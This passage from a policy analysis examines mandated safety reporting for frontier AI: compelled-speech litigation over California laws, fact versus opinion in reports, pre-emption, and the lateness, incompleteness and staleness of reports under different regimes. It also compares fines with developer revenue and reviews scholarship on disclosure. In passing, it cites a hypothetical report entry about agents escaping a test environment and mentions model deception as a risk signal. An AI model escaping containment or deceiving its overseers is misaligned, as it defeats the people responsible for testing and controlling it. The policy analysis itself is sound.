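|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that regulate speech because of its content | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
| Intermediate scrutiny, from the *Central Hudson* case | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* review | Some required commercial disclosures, generally of uncontroversial facts | The disclosure is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome |

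A 2022 California law required large social networks to report to the attorney general on how they defined and moderated content such as hate speech and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, found that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment. Companies would have had to take positions on politically controversial subjects, in categories chosen by the state. The court did not regard the reports as commercial speech, so it applied strict scrutiny, which the requirement failed.

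xAI has fared worse so far against AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The company sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets without compensation, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law. He treated the disclosures as commercial speech that helps consumers choose a model, and thought *Central Hudson* the more fitting test, as quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog.

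Bernal wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). He did not find that the law was constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The state calls AB 2013's disclosures "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). A supporting brief in the appeal, *XAI LLC v Bonta* (2026), argues that the court should apply the more lenient *Zauderer* test.

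### Facts and opinions in a safety report

A frontier safety report contains both facts and opinions. A duty to state facts is easier to defend than a duty to state opinions, because an outsider can show whether a factual statement is true without sharing the company's views.

| Statement in a report | Fact or opinion? |
|---|---|
| Agents escaped from a test environment on 9 July | Fact |
| The model got 56% of 322 virology questions right | Fact, although choosing the test took judgement |
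| The model does not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe | Opinion, based partly on facts |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | Opinion |

California requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophe by numbers of victims and dollars of damage, so a developer could argue that, as in *X Corp.*, the state is forcing it to discuss a contested subject in the state's terms. The state could reply that the developer only has to report what it has already concluded, and that a model's ability to help make a weapon is a property of a product, unlike a view on what counts as hate speech.

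The state's reply seems stronger for public transparency reports, which customers can use to compare models, than for the confidential quarterly summaries, which consumers never see. To defend the summaries, the state would probably rely on its general power to demand information from businesses it regulates. Their confidentiality would help, since the company doesn't have to tell the public anything. Even under strict scrutiny, preventing mass deaths is a more compelling interest than making content moderation more transparent.

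States could reduce the legal risk by asking for more facts and fewer conclusions. A required list of every dangerous-capability test, with its date, method and result, would be easier to defend in court and for an auditor to check. But facts alone can mislead. Readers of METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, for example, needed METR's judgement to know that none of them was reliable. A law could require the company to disclose how the result changes under other scoring rules, which is also factual information.

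### One federal standard or several state laws

Matt Schruers, who leads the tech trade group CCIA, wants a consistent national standard because differing state definitions create uncertainty and cost small businesses the most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But that figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

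These arguments are weaker for frontier safety reports than for AI rules in general. The heaviest duties apply to a few large companies, which can write one framework for California, New York and Illinois and meet the shortest deadline.

A better argument for federal reporting is that federal agencies hold classified knowledge about weapons and can compare a company's claims with intelligence that no state has. Even Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill and opposes broad pre-emption, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

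Fiefia also argues that states can test different approaches while Congress decides, and that a three-year ban would stop them from responding to new dangers. The short life of the 2023 order supports keeping state laws in the meantime. If Congress had overridden state laws because a federal duty existed, Trump's repeal would have left no binding duty. Congress could avoid this by writing the federal duty into a statute and overriding state reporting duties only once federal reports were being filed and checked.

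## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The US federal duty ended before outsiders could judge it, and the state and European duties have hardly begun. Most evidence on how filers behave therefore comes from the four older cases. The table compares all ten cases as they stood in early December 2026.

| Report | Who owes it, and to whom | Deadline | How a failure comes to light | Largest sanction | Sanctions so far | Measured compliance |
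|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to Congress | Federal agencies, to Congress | Varies by statute | A committee or GAO looks | Loss of funds | Spending bans in five fiscal years, for late agreements | 8% of listed duties have a public copy; 29% of agreements late |
| Clinical trial results | Sponsors, to a public registry | One year after the primary completion date | Anyone can work it out from the registry | $15,107 a day | Eight notices, no fines by July 2026 | 40.9% on time in 2019 |
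| Automated-vehicle crashes | Named companies, to NHTSA | Five days, or monthly | Police, victims, journalists | $27,874 a day per violation, up to about $139 million | $1.5 million from Cruise | Unknown |
| Hiring-software audits | Employers, to the public | Yearly | Complaints, website searches | $1,500 a day per violation | None known | 18 of 391 employers posted one |
| Voluntary system cards | AI companies, to the public | None; usually release day | A model appears without a card | Bad publicity | None | No measure of punctuality |
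| California | Frontier developers, to the public and Cal OES | Deployment; quarterly; 15 days for incidents | Whistleblowers, press, attorney general | $1 million per violation | None known under this law | None |
| New York | Frontier developers, to the public and DIGIT | As California, but 72 hours for incidents | A register of large developers | $3 million per later violation | Starts in 2027 | None |
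| Illinois | Frontier developers, to the public and the state | 72 hours for incidents; yearly audit from 2028 | Independent audit | $3 million per later violation | Starts in 2027 | None |
| EU Model Reports | Signatories of the Code, to the AI Office | Release, or 15 business days later; six-monthly updates | AI Office requests and tests | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None known | Not public |
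| US federal duty, 2023–2025 | Frontier developers, to the Commerce Department | Survey; quarterly under the proposed rule | Department staff | None in the proposed rule | None known | Not public |

Only the clinical-trial figure in the last column, 40.9%, is the share of those clearly required by law to report that did so on time. Researchers could calculate it because a federal rule had settled which trials the law covered. DeVito and colleagues cite two studies from before the rule: Prayle and colleagues found in 2012 that 22% of trials had reported, and Anderson and colleagues found in 2015 that 13.4% had reported on time. Both studies included trials that weren't required to report, so we can't tell how much of the later rise came from better compliance.

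The hiring audits have no such denominator, because nobody knows how many of the 391 employers had to post one.

### Why reports are late

State Department officials, lawyers for trial sponsors and Tesla all gave similar reasons for late reporting. They said that someone had left, that nobody was clearly responsible, or that the information was in a system that didn't pass it on.

The trial data suggest that many of these excuses are true, though a filer that delayed on purpose would probably give the same ones. The most experienced sponsors were more punctual, and their odds of reporting at all were about 17 times those of the smallest sponsors. Large sponsors also have bad results they would like to hide, so if concealment were the main cause of missing reports, we wouldn't expect experience to help this much.

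Clerical problems persist because filing late usually has no consequences for the filer, so overworked officials and trial managers put off the report. It helps if other people can see that a deadline has passed, but less than one might hope. Anyone can calculate when a trial's results are due, yet sponsors missed the deadline for 59% of trials.

System cards are the exception, probably because they are due at a launch that the company wants and schedules itself, so staff finish the card as part of preparing for it. This doesn't always happen, as Google showed in 2025. Congress gets a similar effect when it withholds money until an agency files a plan.

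California's transparency reports should benefit from the same habit because they are due by deployment. Its quarterly summaries and incident reports are not tied to a launch, so they are more likely to be late. The trial record also suggests that it may be harder to get reports from foreign developers. Trials conducted entirely outside the United States had less than half the odds of reporting results that trials conducted entirely within it had, although the same law required both to report.

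### Why reports are incomplete

Reports tend to be incomplete when the filer decides what the duty covers. New York employers judge whether a score outweighs a recruiter's opinion, and AI developers judge whether a model's deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. *Privacy Without Remedy* (2026) reports that under California's privacy law, data brokers (companies that trade in personal information) even decide for themselves whether they must register. It also found the law's effect on transparency exceptionally difficult to evaluate because the reporting requirements were ambiguous. It notes the irony that brokers promise centralised records but escape monitoring because their own reports are scattered.

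Leaving information out can also be safer for the filer than reporting it. An employer that posts a bad impact ratio gives evidence to every rejected applicant. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same incentive under AB 2013, California's law on training-data summaries. A developer that discloses what it trained on may expose itself to a copyright or privacy suit, while the civil penalty for breaking the disclosure law is at most $2,500 per violation. Some developers may rationally choose to risk the penalty instead of the suit.

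Gaps in a safety report can remain when nobody compares it with the underlying evidence. For example, when Cruise reviewed its past crash reports, it found four that needed more detail about what the automated driving system had done, according to its consent order with NHTSA.

Clinical trials depart from the pattern. Sponsors often fail to report results, but the results they do submit are usually fairly complete, probably because sponsors enter them in fixed tables that the National Library of Medicine checks. Sponsors also register the trial and its planned measurements near the start, before they know how the treatment will perform, so a reader can notice if one of those measurements is missing from the results.

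AI developers don't register their tests in advance. A company could run 20 evaluations of a model's hacking ability and report only the 12 that went well, and the published document would look complete. The EU's Code requires all the relevant results, but officials have no earlier list of tests to compare them with.

### Why reports go out of date

Reports go out of date mainly when they describe things that are still changing, such as hiring software or an AI model. A crash report or a table of trial results describes something that has already happened, so new facts may require a correction, but the events themselves don't change. Reports to Congress have a related problem, because the duty to write them can continue after the programme they describe has ended.

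The usual remedy is a fixed interval between updates, and simple arithmetic shows how much can change in that time. METR's time horizon for the best models has grown roughly exponentially. If it doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it has grown by a factor of

growth = 2^(*t*/*d*)

With a doubling time of four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, in a quarter. The next table also uses a doubling time of seven months, since nobody knows whether the faster pace will last.

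| Interval | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Duties with this interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | The EU's extension for a full Model Report |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times | California's and New York's summaries of risk from internal use |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times | EU updates for the most capable models on the market |
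| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times | California's framework review, Illinois's audit |

Suppose a company's best model can complete ten-hour tasks in January. At the faster pace, its best model could complete 17-hour tasks by April, 28-hour tasks by July and 80-hour tasks, or two working weeks, by the following January. On this measure, a three-week extension for a Model Report looks harmless, but a yearly document about capabilities would be badly out of date before the next one was due. This matters less for Illinois's audit, which mostly covers procedures.

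The calculation overstates the problem for a model that stays the same. The trend describes the best models available at each date, and much of the growth comes from new models, which need new reports. A six-month-old report on an unchanged model could still be accurate. Also, the time horizon measures ability, and a model that can work eight times as long isn't necessarily eight times as dangerous.

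Duties triggered by a change in the model should therefore work better than fixed dates. California and the EU both have such triggers, but the company judges whether a change is substantial or material. Doubling every four months is growth of about 4% a week. An engineer who compares each week's version with the previous one might never see a material change, even though 13 weeks of this growth compound to the 1.7-fold growth in the table.

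A fixed date limits the damage from that kind of judgement, and a trigger covers sudden changes between dates. The EU requires both for models on the market, but neither the EU nor California requires both for a model that only employees use.

### What a fine is worth to a large developer

In May 2026 Anthropic said its revenue run rate, which projects recent revenue over a full year, was over $47 billion. That is about $129 million a day, or $89,000 a minute. The maximum fine for one violation in California is $1 million, which equals about 11 minutes of revenue at that rate.

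A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the expected penalty, *p* × *F*, exceeds what the company gains from breaking the rule. Suppose it gains one full day's revenue, $129 million. A $1 million fine would not deter it even if the state caught every violation, because the company would still come out $128 million ahead.

The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be about $1.41 billion, which would deter the company if *p* were above roughly 9%. This threshold is the same for a company of any size, because both the gain and the fine grow with revenue. It is higher for a fast-growing company, because the AI Act uses turnover in the preceding financial year. If turnover that year was a quarter of the current run rate, *p* would have to exceed about 37%.

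These figures overstate the weakness of California's fine, because a late report rarely gains a company a full day's revenue. Most customers would keep paying for the old model while staff finished the report on the new one. If a new model raised revenue by 2%, releasing it a day early would bring in about $2.6 million. The profit would be smaller, because the company would also have to pay for the computing power to serve those customers.

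A filer may only want to avoid the work of writing the report. The Commerce Department's estimates for its proposed federal survey came to about 330 hours a year per company. If an hour of staff time costs $200, skipping that work saves $66,000, and a $1 million fine would deter it even if *p* were only 7%. So California's fine is probably large enough to discourage carelessness, but it is much too small to deter a company that would have to delay an important release to comply.

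Fines can also add up across violations. A company earning revenue at Anthropic's rate would need 129 violations in California to lose a day's revenue, or 44 in New York, where the maximum fine rises after the first violation. A court might reach those numbers if it counted each omitted test result as a separate violation.

Reputation and permits can matter more to a company than any of these sums, as Cruise found. But a failure the public never hears about doesn't damage a company's reputation, so the fear of bad publicity does little to enforce California's requirement to submit confidential summaries. The FDA can also seek injunctions or criminal prosecution over missing trial results, and managers may fear those more than a fine their company can afford.

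None of this helps if *p* is zero, as it has been so far for the fines over clinical trials. Against that record, the 9% needed in Europe looks ambitious. But the AI Office has far fewer companies to watch and could plausibly examine them all.

### Does mandated disclosure work at all?

Some legal scholars think better enforcement would be wasted on laws like these. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) found several hundred disclosure requirements in the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois, and reviewed studies of how such requirements had worked in fields like lending and medical consent. They concluded that mandated disclosure chronically fails.

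Their explanation is that too many things have to go right. Legislators must choose useful information, companies must assemble and present it properly, and ordinary people must read it, understand it and use it to make a better decision. If there are five such steps and each succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole process succeeds only about a third of the time.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider add in their 2015 essay for The Regulatory Review, *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, that disclosures compete for attention. A federal agency's simpler mortgage form did well in experiments, but real borrowers receive it in a stack of at least 50 forms, which can exceed a hundred pages. They don't think experts who digest information for the public can make these laws work either, because good experts are a substitute for mandated disclosure and don't need it. They argue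 that nothing is lost by abandoning a disclosure law that doesn't work.

Eric Orts, a professor of legal studies, replied in The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* that Ben-Shahar and Schneider had ignored the successes. He cites company accounts, fuel-economy estimates, greenhouse-gas reports and tax returns, and suggests that having to produce a figure can make a company examine its own conduct. Ben-Shahar and Schneider could fairly object that their argument is about disclosures meant to help consumers choose, which tax returns are not.

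Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil take a middle position. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), they studied 18 disclosure policies and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was for. They think such policies can succeed if the information is accurate, officials keep ahead of companies looking for loopholes, and the design starts from what users need.

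Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) argue in *The Political Economy of Transparency* that disclosure works when users routinely act on the information in their decisions, and the organisation that disclosed it routinely notices and responds. For example, Los Angeles County requires restaurants to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window, where customers see it as they choose a place to eat. Early research found that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C. Hygiene improved, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illnesses.

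American states' attempts to make hospitals disclose medical errors did badly by comparison. Telling an error from an unavoidable complication often takes an expert investigation, most patients ignore hospital report cards, and few people are present when something goes wrong.

#### How the arguments fit the cases

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument fits New York's hiring law well, because a job applicant who learns that software will assess them, or reads its impact ratio, can do little with the information. Their point about competing demands on attention applies to officials too, since agencies were sending Congress about 4,000 reports a year by 1980. They also warn that disclosure can displace better regulation, and California passed SB 53 after its governor vetoed a bill with mandatory safety audits. But the governor's advisers have since proposed binding standards, so the weaker law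 evidently didn't end the debate.

The argument about intermediaries is less convincing. The Bennett Institute can publish a list of overdue trials only because the law makes sponsors register them. New York has no register of hiring software, so outsiders couldn't tell who had broken the law. Clinical trials also contradict the claim that nothing would be lost, since DeVito and colleagues point out that the registry is often the only place where a trial's results appear.

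A larger difficulty is that much of the dispute doesn't concern confidential reports. Ben-Shahar and Schneider write about standard information given to people making choices, and Fung and colleagues distinguish public disclosure from the older practice of collecting facts for officials to use. California's quarterly summaries and the EU's Model Reports belong to the older practice. They need a few officials who understand them and can act, rather than millions of readers.

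The idea that information must become part of a decision still helps distinguish the cases. The US government's preview of GPT-5.6 affected how OpenAI released it, and the AI Office can use a worrying Model Report as grounds to test a model. In California, by contrast, no official decision depends on the quarterly summary, so officials could easily file it without acting on it.

In Los Angeles, county inspectors grade the restaurants, so the restaurants don't report on their own kitchens. The success of the grades therefore supports inspection as much as disclosure. Reporting on frontier AI is more like reporting medical errors, because the company often has the only witnesses and experts can disagree about what a test result means.

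Shen and colleagues apply this literature to AI and describe three gaps in laws on training data: the required information may not serve the law's purpose, the requirement may go unenforced, and accurate disclosures may change nothing. Their example of weak enforcement is American food labels, which people often hold up as a model for AI. In 1994 the FDA sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The government later gave up such sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

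They recommend giving one agency clear responsibility, enough resources and penalties proportionate to the violation. Of the AI laws, the EU's best meets that standard on paper, while California splits the work between two offices.

Disclosure rules can also lead companies to report too much. After food companies had to label sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, since companies are less likely to be penalized for reporting too much than too little. An AI developer that feared a fine for an unreported incident could report every minor glitch.

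Shen and colleagues' pessimism about checking disclosures applies only partly to safety reports. It is extremely hard to tell from a finished model what data went into it or whether people consented to the use of that data. Testing a model's abilities is easier, though the tests are imperfect and the evaluator needs enough access.
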